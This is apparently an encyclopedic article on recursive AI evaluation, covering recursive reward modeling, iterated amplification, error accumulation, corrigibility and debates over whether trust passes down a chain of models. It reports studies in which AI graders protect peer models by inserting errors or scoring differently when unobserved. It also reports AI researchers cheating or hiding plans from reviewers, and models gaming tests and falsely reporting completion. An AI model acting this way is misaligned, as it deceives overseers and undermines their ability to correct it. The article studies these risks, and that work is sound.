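# Error accumulation and trust across levels of recursive AI evaluation

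## How recursive evaluation works and where errors can enter

In recursive evaluation, people judge the work of AI models with help from other AI models, which were themselves trained on judgements people made with the help of still earlier models. It is one approach to the problem of scalable oversight, which Anthropic's *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (2022) describes as supervising systems that may outperform people on most of the skills a task requires. Recursive evaluation could let people judge work that no one could judge alone, but early mistakes can pass from one model to the next, and the final judgement may then be of little use.

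An *evaluator* is a person, a model, or a person with a model's help who judges a piece of work. An *assistant* is a model that helps an evaluator judge, for example by pointing out flaws. The *base evaluator* is the first evaluator in the chain, usually people working without help, and all later evaluations build on their judgement.

### Recursive reward modeling

Many AI models learn partly from human judgments. In reward modeling, people give feedback on samples of a model's work, and a second model, the reward model, learns to predict that feedback. The first model then trains on scores from the reward model, which grades far more samples than people could.

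All of this assumes that people can tell good work from bad. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) lists cases where they often can't. Machine code is too technical, a corporate network has too many interacting parts, and a new gene in an ecosystem may take years to show its effects. The paper proposes recursive reward modeling as a remedy. People first train a model, A1, on their unaided feedback. At each later step *k*, the previous model A(*k*−1) helps them judge the work of the new model A*k*. The help might be a summary, background information, or the answer to a smaller problem that the person has split off.

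One of Leike and colleagues' examples is a model that writes fantasy novels, which nobody wants to grade by reading every draft to the end. Stretched over three generations, the example could go like this:

- A1 learns to summarise single chapters. A person can read a chapter and its summary in one sitting, so people grade A1 unaided.
- A2 learns to write a reader's report on a whole manuscript: whether the plot holds together, whether the characters stay consistent. The people grading A2 haven't read the manuscript. They compare its report with A1's chapter summaries and open the text itself only where something looks odd.
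- A3 learns to write the novels. People grade each novel mostly on the strength of A2's report.

By the third generation, a person may have read only a few pages of the book they are grading. Leike and colleagues expected users to do a smaller share of the evaluation as the generation number *k* grows, and to leave more of the detail to systems they have come to trust.

Suppose A1 has a slight tendency to leave out subplots. The people who graded it didn't mind, since a summary has to leave something out. A2 can then earn full marks for reports that ignore subplots, because nothing in the summaries contradicts them. And A3 can fill its novels with subplots that go nowhere without lowering its grade. Leike and colleagues warned more generally that if the evaluation neglects some aspect of the work, the next model may push that aspect in any direction. They suggested training another assistant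 to look for neglected aspects. They left open whether small mistakes in one model grow into larger ones in the next, or whether the process can be made to dampen them.

The scheme also assumes that judging work is easier than producing it. BlueDot Impact, an organisation that runs introductory courses on AI, illustrates this with the Olympic 100 metres, where everybody can see who won a race that hardly any of them could have run. In a more exact example from computer science, finding a round trip through a network that visits every point exactly once can take exponential time with known methods, while checking a proposed trip is quick. Leike and colleagues admitted exceptions, such as yes-or-no questions, where the answer is so short that checking it may take as much work as finding it. They argued that the assumption holds again once the answer has to come with an explanation. That seems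 right for a mathematical proof but is much less obvious for a long-range forecast. The recursion also requires A1's task to be simpler and narrower than A2's, because otherwise people have no easier place to begin.

### Iterated amplification

*Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) describes a related scheme that starts with answering questions rather than grading. A human expert H receives a question too big to answer alone, splits it into subquestions, gives each one to a copy of a model X, and combines the answers. The paper calls this team Amplify^H(X). Forming the team is the *amplification* step, and the team is slower than X but better. In the *distillation* step, X learns to produce the team's answer directly. The improved X then joins the team, and the cycle repeats.

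At the start, X answers at random and H does all the work. X learns the easy answers first. H can then rely on X for the easy parts of slightly harder questions, X learns the answers to those, and so on. If all goes well, X ends up approximating what an exponentially large team of copies of H would conclude. *Learning complex goals with iterated amplification* (2018), OpenAI's plain-language account of the method, says that people must be able to break a task into parts and do the smallest tasks themselves. For example, they might break defending a computer network into considering attacks on the servers, attacks on the routers, and how the two might interact. One of the smallest tasks might be deciding whether a line in a log file looks suspicious.

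Christiano and colleagues tested the cycle on five toy puzzles, with a hand-written program in the place of the human. In one puzzle a fixed rule σ reshuffles up to 64 items, and X has to work out where an item *x* lands after as many as 63 reshuffles. The program knows little more than one trick:

σ^(2k)(x) = σ^k(σ^k(x))

One can find where an item lands after 2*k* reshuffles by asking where it lands after *k*, then asking the same question about that position. X learned all five puzzles almost as quickly as a model that learned from the correct answers, but it was always somewhat less accurate than the team it was copying. The team did slightly worse on questions of a given depth than X did on questions one step shallower, because one deep answer requires several shallow answers to be right. So some error built up even with flawless decompositions and no bad faith. The loss was small, and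 Christiano and colleagues acknowledged that the puzzles don't show whether people can break down messy real problems.

The two schemes are closely related. Leike and colleagues classed theirs as an instance of iterated amplification in which the model learns from rewards, and a commenter on *New safety research agenda*, the post that announced their paper, noted that Christiano had already suggested applying reward modeling recursively. In practice, people divide up the question itself in Christiano's scheme, while in recursive reward modeling they divide up only the evaluation, and the model being evaluated can work by any method.

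Neither scheme seems to have been used outside research. According to *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026), there is no documented case of a frontier AI company using scalable oversight protocols like these in production.

### Levels and generations

"Recursive" can refer to two different things here, and discussions of error often run them together.

A *level* is one layer of judgement inside a single evaluation. If a model proposes a plan, an assistant names the plan's worst weakness, and a second assistant disputes whether that weakness is real, the evaluation has two levels of criticism. One model could play all three parts in turn. Leike and colleagues compare such layers to logical formulas of the form ∃x ∀y φ(x, y), which here means that there is a plan *x* that the person still approves, whatever objection *y* an assistant raises. Each further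 level adds another "there is" or "for every".

A *generation* is one round of training, in which assistants from the previous round help train the next model. The novel-writing chain has three generations, but each evaluation in it is shallow because one assistant reports and a person decides.

The original papers make it easy to confuse rounds of training with levels of decomposition. Leike and colleagues describe a sequence of separately trained models for clarity, but note that in practice it may be better to train them all jointly, or to use copies of one model in the different roles. In iterated amplification, each round of training adds only one step of decomposition, so the depth accumulates over the rounds.

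A mistake at one level of evaluation spoils one verdict, which someone can reopen, but a mistake that gets into a new model's training affects every judgement that model later helps with.

### Accuracy and alignment

An assistant's *accuracy* depends on whether its verdicts are right, while its *alignment* depends on what it is trying to do. An *aligned assistant* tries to help the evaluator reach the right verdict and has no conflicting aim.

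An aligned assistant can still be wrong. In the novel example, A1's only purpose is to write useful summaries, but its summaries still mislead people. Humans make good-faith errors too. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of nineteenth-century physicists, who widely accepted a luminiferous aether, a medium supposed to carry light. A referee at the time could have judged papers on the aether in good faith and got them wrong.

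The reverse case, an accurate assistant that is misaligned, used to be hypothetical. In *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models*, Potter and colleagues (2026) asked AI models to carry out tasks such as grading another model's work, where a failing grade meant shutdown for the model under review. Some graders protected that model without being instructed to, for example by inserting errors into their reports. According to Fortune's *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* (2026), in some cases a grader scored accurately when it believed people were watching and adjusted the scores when it believed they weren't. Anyone who checked only the supervised grades would have found an accurate assistant. A replication, *Peer preservation in LLMs*, reran the experiments on five of the models and confirmed the direction of the effect but not its size. In a further test, the graders favoured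 human colleagues facing dismissal about as much, so the behaviour doesn't seem to be a loyalty specific to machines.

More skill or better examples may well correct an aligned assistant's mistakes, but a misaligned assistant needs a different fix, because more skill makes it harder to catch.

### Three kinds of error

*Random* errors vary independently from one judgment to the next, so repeated judgments can reduce them. If an evaluator is right 80% of the time and its errors are independent, the majority verdict from nine judgments of the same item will be right about 98% of the time. *Systematic* errors fall on the same items, or lean the same way, every time. If the evaluator always misjudges the same fifth of the items, accuracy stays at 80% however many votes are taken. *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, by researchers at the UK AI Security Institute, says that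 avoiding these errors means asking different questions, since repeating the old ones removes only noise. *Deliberate* errors are those a model makes on purpose, to serve an aim that conflicts with the evaluator's. They are the least predictable of the three because they can appear exactly where nobody is checking.

Systematic and deliberate errors can look identical from the outside. In *Context Over Content*, Gupta, Nair and colleagues (2026) gave three AI judges the same 1,520 responses, with and without a sentence about how the verdicts would affect the model being judged. In the most extreme case, the share of a set of subtly harmful responses that one judge flagged as unsafe fell from 33.1% to 23.3% when it was told that high scores would lead to the model's release to millions of users. Most shifts were smaller, but they were mainly towards leniency. A keyword search through 4,560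 of that judge's written chains of reasoning found no mention of the consequences. The verdicts alone can't show whether the judge was deliberately protecting the other model or had a trained habit of leniency when stakes are mentioned. Habit seems likelier, since a judge that was weighing the consequences should have become stricter before a mass release.

Errors can get into the loop at four points.

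Human evaluators get tired and inconsistent, which adds random error. Their deference to AI is a more serious problem. In *Confirmation Bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) gave people hard two-choice questions and a chatbot to consult. The chatbot alone got 75% right, and the people consulting it got 69%. In a second experiment, participants researched a model's answers online and became more confident in them, even when the answers were wrong. The models were old (GPT-3.5 and GPT-4), but people have more reason to defer to a better model.

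**The assistant's advice** can introduce all three kinds of error: a one-off misreading, a persistent blind spot like A1's for subplots, or a deliberately skewed grade.

**The reward model** learns from a limited sample of verdicts and must predict the rest. Leike and colleagues reproduce an experiment with Atari games in which researchers froze a reward model and trained a new agent against it. The reward model's score kept rising while the real game score collapsed. Errors at this stage are mostly systematic, because an agent that finds a loophole keeps using it.

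Training can stall or explore too little, so even a correct reward model doesn't guarantee a model that behaves accordingly. Bowkis and colleagues argue that when a model learns from human approval, the errors that survive are the ones reviewers are least likely to notice. *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion* (2026) recounts a self-play experiment in which an AI judge's pass rate rose from 0.72 to 0.94 while true accuracy stayed at 0.20. A model carries any faults it has when training ends, including any aim of its own, into its next job as an assistant.

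Bowkis and colleagues examine what is now the highest-stakes version of this loop. AI companies may use each generation of research agents to help show that the next is not scheming, meaning covertly pursuing a hidden objective. Agent 0 would help supply this evidence for Agent 1, Agent 1 would do the same for Agent 2, and so on. They argue that systematic errors could make this plan fail even if no agent sabotages it. They also think it is unclear whether recursive reward modeling works on tasks where human judgement is unreliable.

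### Three views

Some researchers hold that reliability can pass down the chain, as in a proof by induction. They argue that if the first assistant is aligned and each new model is only slightly more capable than its evaluator, trust in the first extends to the last. Others expect alignment to weaken along the chain, because each evaluation misses some flaws and the next model then learns from an evaluator that has them. A third view is that the evidence people and tests supply from outside limits what recursion can achieve. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026), a survey of self-improving systems, similarly concludes that any such loop is limited by the quality of the signal that replaces human judgement.

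## The view that reliability can be passed on

The most hopeful view of recursive evaluation is structured like a proof by induction, a comparison Leike and colleagues made. To prove something about every whole number from 1 up, it is enough to show that it holds for 1, and that whenever it holds for one number it also holds for the next. Here the assistants A1, A2, A3 and so on take the place of the numbers.

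The base case is A1, whose task is so limited that people can check its work without help and train it until it is both good at the task and aligned. For the inductive step, suppose that A(*k*−1) is aligned. Because A*k* is only slightly more capable, a person working with A(*k*−1) can judge it well enough to train it to be aligned too. If both parts hold, trust in A1 carries over to A2, then to A3, and eventually to models that no unaided person could assess. The *capability gap*, meaning how much more capable the judged model is than its evaluator, stays small at every step, even if the last model is far more capable than the first.

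Leike and colleagues wrote that the argument works only if the accumulation of errors has a limit. A step in a mathematical proof loses nothing, but alignment and accuracy are matters of degree, and a chain of models could lose a little of each at every step.

### The premises

The argument needs at least five premises. Three of them concern accuracy:

- Unaided people judge the first assistant's work correctly, or at least without a consistent lean.
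- Judging stays easier than doing, so that a person with help from A(*k*−1) can keep up with A*k*.
- Mistakes in one generation don't cause larger mistakes in the next. Leike and colleagues suggested using several agents together, or training agents to look for errors and counteract them.

The other two concern alignment:

- Training on good judgements produces a model that aims at what the judgements reward, and not just one that scores well.
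- An assistant that was aligned on its old task stays aligned when it takes up the new job of helping to judge its successor.

Ajeya Cotra's summary of Christiano's scheme, *Iterated Distillation and Amplification*, adds that any part of the system that doesn't come from training, such as a search procedure, must also preserve alignment.

Stuart Armstrong addressed the premise about new jobs in *Problems with Amplification/Distillation*, arguing that most systems are aligned only under certain conditions. A spam filter, for example, is aligned with its users as long as it can't influence who sends or receives messages. If it gained that power, its past record would be little evidence that it was still aligned. Armstrong therefore thought that people should ask whether each new model will be aligned on the tasks they will use it for. If he is right, the induction works only if the chain passes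 on a disposition to behave well even on tasks the model has never encountered.

### Why the assistant must be aligned

If people checked everything an assistant told them, it would save them little work. So they leave some of its answers unchecked, and there the assistant effectively decides the verdict. An assistant whose aim conflicted with theirs could use this to approve a successor that shares the aim, and the successor could then do the same. A good record of accuracy doesn't rule this out, because it covers only the questions people were able to check.

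How aligned the assistant must be depends on how much of its work the person still checks. In *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach* (2022), Leike defended OpenAI's plan to use AI for alignment research. He argued that the model needs only enough alignment to help with that narrow task, and that people should still mistrust its work and discard whatever they can't evaluate rigorously.

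Suppose a model writes code that works only if some large number is prime, and the model offers no evidence that it is. An assistant can point out the missing evidence, and the person throws the code away. This is the right response whether the model had a sound intuition it couldn't explain or was trying to sneak in a bug, but it means people sometimes throw away good work. By contrast, a program that proves theorems doesn't need to be aligned for its proofs to be trustworthy, since a simple proof checker can verify every line.

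Checking works much better on what an assistant claims than on what it leaves out. If an assistant reports that a queen dies in chapter 4 of a novel and gives a speech in chapter 30, a person can open both chapters. If it doesn't mention the contradiction, the person doesn't know where to look. Leike accepted that an assistant might not mention every flaw it knows of, provided people have some other way to find the rest. He was also reassured by a measurement of how many flaws a model can recognise but doesn't mention when asked for criticism. This gap was smaller than he had expected, although it didn't shrink in larger models.

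Leike's caveat was about work designed to fool its judge. For example, someone can plant a hidden backdoor in a model by controlling only the random numbers used in its training. A reviewer who had never heard of this trick would approve the code. Human checking can therefore make up fairly well for a lazy or forgetful assistant, but it is weak protection against one that colludes with the model under review.

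### Leike's case for a shorter chain

Leike gave five reasons for optimism in 2022. First, language models start out with a lot of information about human preferences, and they had proved easier to steer than he had expected. Second, judging alignment research is easier than doing it. Third, researchers can measure their progress and improve step by step. Fourth, language models will become capable enough to do useful research. Fifth, people don't have to solve the whole problem; they only need a system that can make more progress on alignment than they can.

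That last reason supports the inductive argument most, because it shortens the chain. Leike thought recursive reward modeling had to work only until people could use it to supervise a lot of alignment research, and he didn't expect it to work indefinitely.

His evidence that research is easier to judge than to produce was less convincing. Writing a paper for NeurIPS, a large machine learning conference, takes perhaps 1,000 hours, and reviewing it takes about 12. Yet when two committees reviewed the same papers, they agreed on 77% of the decisions to accept or reject. However, two committees that each accepted a quarter of papers at random would agree on about 62%. Both committees could also agree on a wrong decision because they share a blind spot.

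By January 2026, Leike, then at Anthropic, was more optimistic about alignment than he had ever been. In *Alignment is not solved* (2026), he described automated audits in which one model tries to get another to misbehave and a third judges the transcript. Anthropic's models had improved markedly on these audits over six months of 2025, and fairly simple additions to the training data accounted for much of the improvement.

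He also restated the goal as building a model that is as good at alignment research as people are, and that they trust more than themselves to do it. People would still be able to read and understand its work, because it would be in their own field. And if humans could eventually find out how to align a superintelligence, so could a model at their level.

This raises the base case considerably, from a model that summarises chapters to one that does research. The later steps still have to work, but the research model would take over finding out how to make them work. Leike acknowledged that his team had spent much of 2025 on overseeing hard "fuzzy" tasks, which have no clear test of success, and had made little progress. He counted automated alignment research among these tasks, but hoped that enough of it could be made measurable.

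### The basin of attraction

Christiano proposed corrigibility as the disposition the chain should pass on. In *Corrigibility* (2017), he called an AI corrigible if it helps people find out whether they built the right AI, correct its mistakes, stay informed about its behaviour and remain in control of it.

He started from the worry that an agent will generally prefer to build successors that share its own preferences. If its picture of what people want is slightly distorted, it passes the distortion on, and the next agent may add another. A corrigible agent instead prefers successors that share the *overseer's* preferences. It may be wrong about what these are, but it can still tell that the overseer would want it to be less wrong, so it helps people find and fix its errors.

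A corrigible version of the chapter summariser in the novel-writing example might still leave out subplots at first, but it would tell its graders about the omissions and ask whether they minded.

Christiano concluded that many roughly right starting points lead to the same good outcome, and he called the set of these starting points a basin of attraction. On this view, when a series of AI systems design their successors, small errors tend to be corrected rather than lead to failure.

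The claim can be written as a simple inequality. Let *d*ₖ be the distance between what generation *k* aims at and what people want. Then, as long as *d*ₖ is below some limit *r*,

*d*ₖ₊₁ ≤ *c* · *d*ₖ + ε, with *c* < 1

Here *c* is the share of the old error that survives correction, and ε is the new error that each generation adds. The error levels off at or below ε/(1 − *c*). If half the old error survives and each generation adds 0.1, the error levels off at 0.2. The chain is safe if 0.2 is below *r*, and so inside the basin. Christiano gave no formula and warned that his argument was informal. Nobody seems to have measured any of these quantities.

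If Christiano is right, the induction becomes much less fragile, because each generation can be a little off without endangering the next. He thought people could then treat failures as separate events and stop worrying about every slight deviation.

Christiano excluded from the basin any agent that shares its overseer's long-term values and defers only because deferring serves those values. A slight difference in values would turn such an agent and its overseer into adversaries. The agent he had in mind defers because its overseer currently wants it to. He expected models to learn this easily, since it takes little insight to predict that people object to being misled, and smarter models should predict it better. He admitted that learned corrigibility could still fail on inputs unlike those in training. He thought the most plausible remedy was adversarial training, in which developers search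 for inputs that make a model fail and train it on them.

### Whether the basin survives new conditions

Jeremy Gillen made the main objection in *The corrigibility basin of attraction is a misleading gloss* (2025). He imagines someone building a new kind of cargo ship that must survive an ocean storm after ten years at sea, with only a lake for testing. Leaks and drag show up quickly and are easy to fix. After that, testing on the lake reveals nothing new, and the builder has to work out from theory what storms and salt will do.

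Gillen thinks AI developers are in the same position. They test a model while it has little power and has hardly thought about its own aims. Later it may have run ten large research projects, redesigned parts of itself and examined its own motives. For example, a model might seek the approval of an imagined overseer, but only on matters where it believes the overseer knows more. Once it knows more than the overseer about everything, the habit no longer restrains it, and no earlier test would have revealed this. Developers also tend to fix bad behaviour by training against examples of it, which may remove the cause or only teach the model to pass tests.

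A corrigible model would presumably try to warn its developers. But Gillen argues that before conditions change, the model is guessing about the future just as its developers are.

A commenter replied that there should be an intermediate stage in which the model is beginning to meet the new conditions, notices that something is off, and reports it while it still wants to help. Gillen accepted this for gradual changes, such as a model slowly coming to know more than its overseer, but he expected most changes of mind to be quick. Another reply compared the process to people losing their religion, often in stages and with long periods of doubt, and Gillen agreed that this was a decent analogy. The developers would be like the pastor, who sometimes notices the doubts in time.

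Eliezer Yudkowsky had raised a related worry, that a model might seem corrigible while it is weak and then reinterpret the principle once it is smarter. Christiano answered that corrigibility would shape how the model reasons, rather than being a rule it could reconsider.

Gillen concluded that the approach is almost certain to fail, which seems too confident. He based his estimate on imagining possible hidden flaws and judging how plausible each one is, and he concedes that this method can exaggerate the risk. But his objection shows that even if there is a basin around today's models, there might not be one around much more capable models. Supporters of the approach have no better data. Max Harms, who proposes making corrigibility a model's only goal, said in a podcast interview that essentially no experiments had tested his version of the idea.

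### Evidence for small steps

More evidence exists on whether small steps help. Burns and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, ran some early experiments with models from the GPT-4 family. They trained a small model on a task, had it label new examples, and trained a larger model on those imperfect labels. Then they measured how much of the gap between the two models the larger one recovered:

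recovered share = (larger model's accuracy with weak labels − small model's accuracy) / (larger model's accuracy with correct labels − small model's accuracy)

Suppose the small model gets 60% right, and the larger one would reach 80% with correct labels. If the larger model reaches 70% with the small model's labels, it has recovered half the gap. If it copied the small model, mistakes included, it would recover none of the gap.

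To test small steps, Burns and colleagues put two models of intermediate size between the smallest and the largest. Each model labelled examples for the next one up. The results depended on the task:

| Task | Direct training on weak labels | Effect of intermediate steps |
|---|---|---|
| Chess puzzles | Over 40% recovered across some small gaps, close to nothing from the smallest supervisors | Clear improvement, especially for the largest models |
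| Language tasks | Over 20% recovered even across very large gaps, often over 50% for the largest models | Small improvement in early tests |
| Predicting which chatbot answers people prefer | Roughly 10% recovered | No improvement in early tests |

Small steps helped in chess because wide gaps hurt performance there. In the other two settings, wide gaps did no worse than narrow ones, so intermediate models had little to fix. The failure on human preferences is the most worrying of these results, since reward models predict human preferences. Burns and colleagues concluded that simple bootstrapping wouldn't be enough to align models much smarter than their supervisors.

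On the language tasks, changing the training method helped far more than taking smaller steps. Burns and colleagues added a loss term that encouraged the larger model to keep its own confident answers when they conflicted with the weak labels. With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, this raised the median recovery from about 25% to nearly 80%. EleutherAI's *weak to strong* repeated the basic experiment with open models on 21 language datasets. The larger model consistently outperformed its supervisor, and of the modifications tried, only a similar confidence term showed signs of helping reliably.

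These experiments leave out much of what the induction needs. They included no human participants and no assistants to help with judging. The larger models had also already been trained on plenty of human-level work, so the weak labels may only have elicited knowledge from that training. A model that is better than people at some task might lack such knowledge.

### A weaker model trains a stronger one

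Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, came closer to the real situation. In their main experiments, copies of Claude Opus 4.8 acted as researchers, looking for training methods that would reduce ten known failures, such as deception and flattery, in small open models. Fixed benchmarks scored each attempt. The best methods also worked on benchmarks that the AI researchers had never seen, and on models up to 4.7 times larger. When the AI researchers worked against a single benchmark, the improvements didn't carry over.

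Chen and colleagues then reversed the arrangement, giving Claude Sonnet 5 the job of fixing an early version of the slightly stronger Claude Opus 4.8. The two scored 156 and 158 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a general measure of model ability. The early version had received some alignment training, but not most of what Anthropic gives its released models. Sonnet 5 could create training data but couldn't invent new training methods. It had to address all ten failures together, and the experimenters rejected any solution that made one of them significantly worse, or that made Opus 4.8 refuse more harmless requests or notice more often that it was being tested.

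This experiment replaced the fixed benchmarks with Petri, an automated audit that tests a model in simulated situations. Sonnet 5 tried more than 50 solutions in about 60 hours. The best solution scored 65% on the audit, compared with 72% for the released Opus 4.8. That solution used about 2,400 training examples, while Tülu 3, an openly published training pipeline, used roughly 300,000 comparisons between answers.

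This is good evidence that a model can do much of the work of aligning a slightly stronger one when it has a reliable way to measure success. It is weaker evidence for the inductive step. The gap between the models was tiny, there was only one generation, and Sonnet 5 didn't have to judge the stronger model, because the audit did that. The 65% is also a score on the same audit that Sonnet 5 was trying to improve, so it probably overstates the result. Chen and colleagues deliberately chose failures they could measure, and cited the warning from Bowkis and colleagues that automated research is more dangerous where people have to rely on their own flawed judgement.

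They acknowledge that much remains untested. Benchmarks and audits only approximate how a model behaves in real use, and they did not check whether the improvements would last through extensive further training on other tasks. Some failures have no benchmark because they are new, or because they were too minor in weaker models for anyone to write one, so an automated researcher has nothing to test its work against. Other failures may appear only after days of independent work, whereas each attempt in the main experiments took about 30 minutes of training on a single chip. Chen and colleagues worry that alignment could therefore improve more slowly than capability.

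They also looked for cheating by the AI researchers and confirmed it in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In most of these, the researcher resubmitted an unchanged method to try for a luckier score. Some tried to disguise a forbidden plan from the model that reviewed their proposals. None of the cheating attempts were among the reported methods, but Chen and colleagues cautioned that these researchers weren't trying very hard to avoid detection.

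## The view that alignment is lost along the way

In 2018 Eliezer Yudkowsky published a critique of Christiano's amplification scheme that includes Christiano's replies. The scheme's inductive argument depends on a team of aligned but limited agents producing a more capable agent that is also aligned. Yudkowsky doubted that even one such step would work.

### Aligned parts and the whole they make up

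Yudkowsky started from the philosopher John Searle's Chinese room, a thought experiment in which a person who speaks only English sits in a room and answers Chinese messages by following written rules for handling the symbols. Searle used it to argue that following rules isn't the same as understanding. Yudkowsky thought the room as a whole could understand Chinese even though the person inside doesn't. But then the person has no influence over the replies. If the messages are about ordering dinner, the order won't reflect what the person likes to eat.

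Christiano described large-scale amplification as people who each work for one day, pass questions to one another and never see the whole picture. Yudkowsky called this a "Chinese Room Bureaucracy". He thought an agent's good intentions can guide only what it understands. Suppose each member of the bureaucracy can learn algebra in a day but not calculus, and the task is to invent Hessian-free optimisation, a way of training neural networks that depends on second derivatives. Yudkowsky expected the bureaucracy either to fail or to succeed by running some cleverer process that its members don't understand. Even if they were all kind and free to depart from the rules whenever they saw fit, they might still be unable to tell whether the invention was serving a good purpose.

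The people grading novels in the novel-writing chain have a mild version of this problem.

Christiano replied that he had never claimed a system is aligned because its parts are. In his view, misalignment comes from specific optimisation pressures inside a system. He wanted to start with weak agents that weren't doing any harmful optimisation, combine them in a way that added capability but no harmful optimisation, and repeat. He granted that a team of aligned agents could still carry out harmful optimisation together, which would bring back the original problem. Yudkowsky gave the example of a team that ends up running a search for whatever its members approve of most. If the search is powerful enough, it will find ways to manipulate them.

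Both men accepted that good parts don't guarantee a good whole. They disagreed about whether hard thinking can be split into pieces small enough for someone to follow each one. Christiano hoped to settle this with experiments on simple tasks, but his puzzle experiments left the question open.

They also disagreed about what would keep a growing team working toward its intended goal. Christiano had offered AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, as a model of amplification. AlphaGo searches ahead for good moves, trains a network to predict what the search would find, and then uses that network to search better. Yudkowsky answered that the rules of Go keep AlphaGo aimed at winning because they determine who won. He contrasted it with a hypothetical network that plays a little better the longer it runs. One could train a second network to jump straight to the state the first reaches after 100 steps,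 run it further from there, and repeat. Without game results to learn from, nothing ensures that the play keeps improving.

A team of people would likewise have only its own opinion of how well it was doing. Christiano agreed that amplification can't do better than letting a person think for as long as they like. But he believed that people given that much time would eventually reach good enough answers, so his case relies heavily on the base evaluator.

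### Inexact copies

Christiano's approach excited Yudkowsky because he thought exact imitation would avoid most of these dangers. An exact copy of a trustworthy person is as trustworthy as the person. But no trained model is an exact copy, so he asked how quickly this guarantee weakens as the copy becomes less accurate.

He answered that it depends on how the copy differs. A copy of Christiano that was exactly like him but five IQ points duller would almost certainly be safe, but a copy that merely passes for human in conversation might not be, because it could have any harmful property that people can't detect. In a chain, the copying also repeats, since the next model imitates a team of copies.

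Yudkowsky added that imitating someone well is usually harder than outperforming them. It is harder to write a Go program whose play scholars can't tell from a famous master's than to write one that beats him. People are far smarter than a pocket calculator, but they need pencil and paper to imitate one. Developers might therefore need a very powerful and possibly dangerous AI before they could take the first step. If they settled for a weaker one, the copies would be worse and the guarantee would shrink.

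Christiano agreed that perfect imitation wasn't realistic and said he wasn't counting on it. His copies could "mess up all over the place" as long as none of them did any harmful optimisation. On his view, accuracy could fall from one generation to the next, provided alignment didn't. This reply is coherent, but it depends entirely on being able to tell a clumsy model from a harmful one.

Checking models against real people could also take a lot of human time. Yudkowsky recalled an earlier version of the plan, in which developers would train a million predictors of human behaviour and compare them with an actual person wherever they disagreed. He estimated, without much confidence, that removing a single dishonest predictor might take 14 million comparisons, each requiring a day of thought from a person. Christiano guessed that a small, fixed number would be enough. But by then he had grown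 pessimistic about that version and preferred methods for verifying models and looking inside them.

### X and only X

Yudkowsky's most concrete objection was a problem he called "X-and-only-X". Suppose developers ask for a program that solves a Rubik's Cube. They can easily test for X, solving the cube, by running the program, and can reward it for using fewer moves. But the program might also do some additional Y, such as manipulating the computer's memory so that it gives off mobile phone signals. Testing that the program hasn't been optimised for any Y is much harder, because Y could be anything. A developer who doesn't care about Y can train on the test for X and finish early.

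Christiano's answer had two parts. One was informed oversight, in which a smarter overseer examines a weaker agent's proposed action and can also see into its reasoning, for example because the two share some of their internal parameters. The other was to find the situations in which an agent would behave worst, or to show, by proof or by understanding its internals, that it wouldn't behave badly. He considered both hard, and said that if someone convinced him either was impossible, he would be largely convinced that his approach was doomed.

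Christiano expected to get the smarter overseer from amplification and the induction, so informed oversight can protect a step in the chain only if the earlier steps went well. An induction is supposed to work this way, so the argument isn't circular, but one failed step also disables the check on the next.

By the end, Christiano accepted all of Yudkowsky's objections as real difficulties. They still disagreed about how hard the difficulties were, and neither had experiments to support his view. Yudkowsky thought the scheme couldn't produce an aligned, powerful AI unless its builders already had an aligned superintelligence. Christiano saw no reason to be so pessimistic yet, and thought that rival approaches would run into many of the same problems.

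### Failure without a bad agent

Yudkowsky's worst cases involve a system that works against its overseers. Bowkis and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute set this possibility aside and argue that a chain could fail anyway.

In the plan they examine, Agent *N* and human researchers assess Agent *N*+1 by estimating the probability that it isn't scheming. For the chain to continue, each assessment must also cover whether people will be able to check the new agent's research well enough to trust what it contributes to the next assessment. An agent could be well-meaning and still produce research that people can't check well enough.

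Bowkis and colleagues worry more about a convincing but wrong assessment than about finding no way to align the next agent, since in the second case researchers would know they had failed and could stop. They expect wrong assessments because a lot of alignment research consists of "fuzzy" tasks, including some on which human judgement is systematically flawed. Researchers cannot safely test whether an agent would cause a catastrophe by giving it the chance, so they have to judge what indirect evidence implies, such as honesty tests or experiments on weaker models. Agents that learn from flawed judgements will repeat the errors, and reviewers who make the same errors will approve the result.

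Most sciences face the same problem and progress anyway, because later experiments expose earlier mistakes. In alignment, a mistake may come to light only when a company has already deployed a dangerous model. Bowkis and colleagues also give five reasons why errors in AI research would be harder to spot than errors in human research:

- Training on human approval removes only the mistakes that reviewers notice.
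- Models make mistakes that people wouldn't think to look for. A research agent might name a file "scheming_test.py" and so reveal the purpose of the test to the model taking it. Models can also recognise who wrote a text from subtle clues, which is a leak that few reviewers would check for.
- Copies of a model share their parameters, training data and training process, so their work has more errors in common than the work of separate human researchers.
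- Agents can produce far more research than people can. Reviewers then have less time for each study and more trouble seeing how the studies depend on one another.
- Aligning a superintelligence may require arguments that people can't follow at all.

These reasons aren't equally strong. A strange mistake can be easy to see once somebody looks, as with the file name. People could refuse to rely on arguments they can't follow, as Leike recommended, although the chain might then have to stop. Training on approval and shared errors are harder to fix, because adding more reviewers doesn't help if they all overlook the same things.

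Bowkis and colleagues note that, on coding tasks that were impossible to complete honestly, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time and GPT-5.5 falsely reported having finished a task in 29% of samples. These figures show that bad work is common on hard tasks, but they don't measure how many errors go unnoticed, because the developers caught these cases.

The problem gets worse once agents also design the measures that AI researchers try to improve. At present, people usually design these measures, such as the recovered share in the weak-to-strong experiments. If an agent's measure has a hidden flaw, every later study that optimises for that measure inherits the flaw.

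### Ten papers and one assumption

An assessment can be wrong even if every study in it is sound. Bowkis and colleagues imagine that Agent *N* has written ten papers, each with evidence that Agent *N*+1 isn't scheming. If the papers are independent, they make scheming look very unlikely. But all ten might rest on the same theory of how models behave. The researchers give the example of the persona selection model, roughly the idea that a model acts out one of many characters it learned from human writing. If the theory is wrong, none of the ten papers is good evidence against scheming.

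Suppose, for illustration, that people start with even odds that Agent *N*+1 is scheming. An honest agent passes the test in each of ten papers, while a scheming agent has a 50% chance of passing each one. If the tests are independent, a schemer passes all ten about once in a thousand attempts, so the probability that an agent that passes them all is scheming falls from 50% to about 0.1%.

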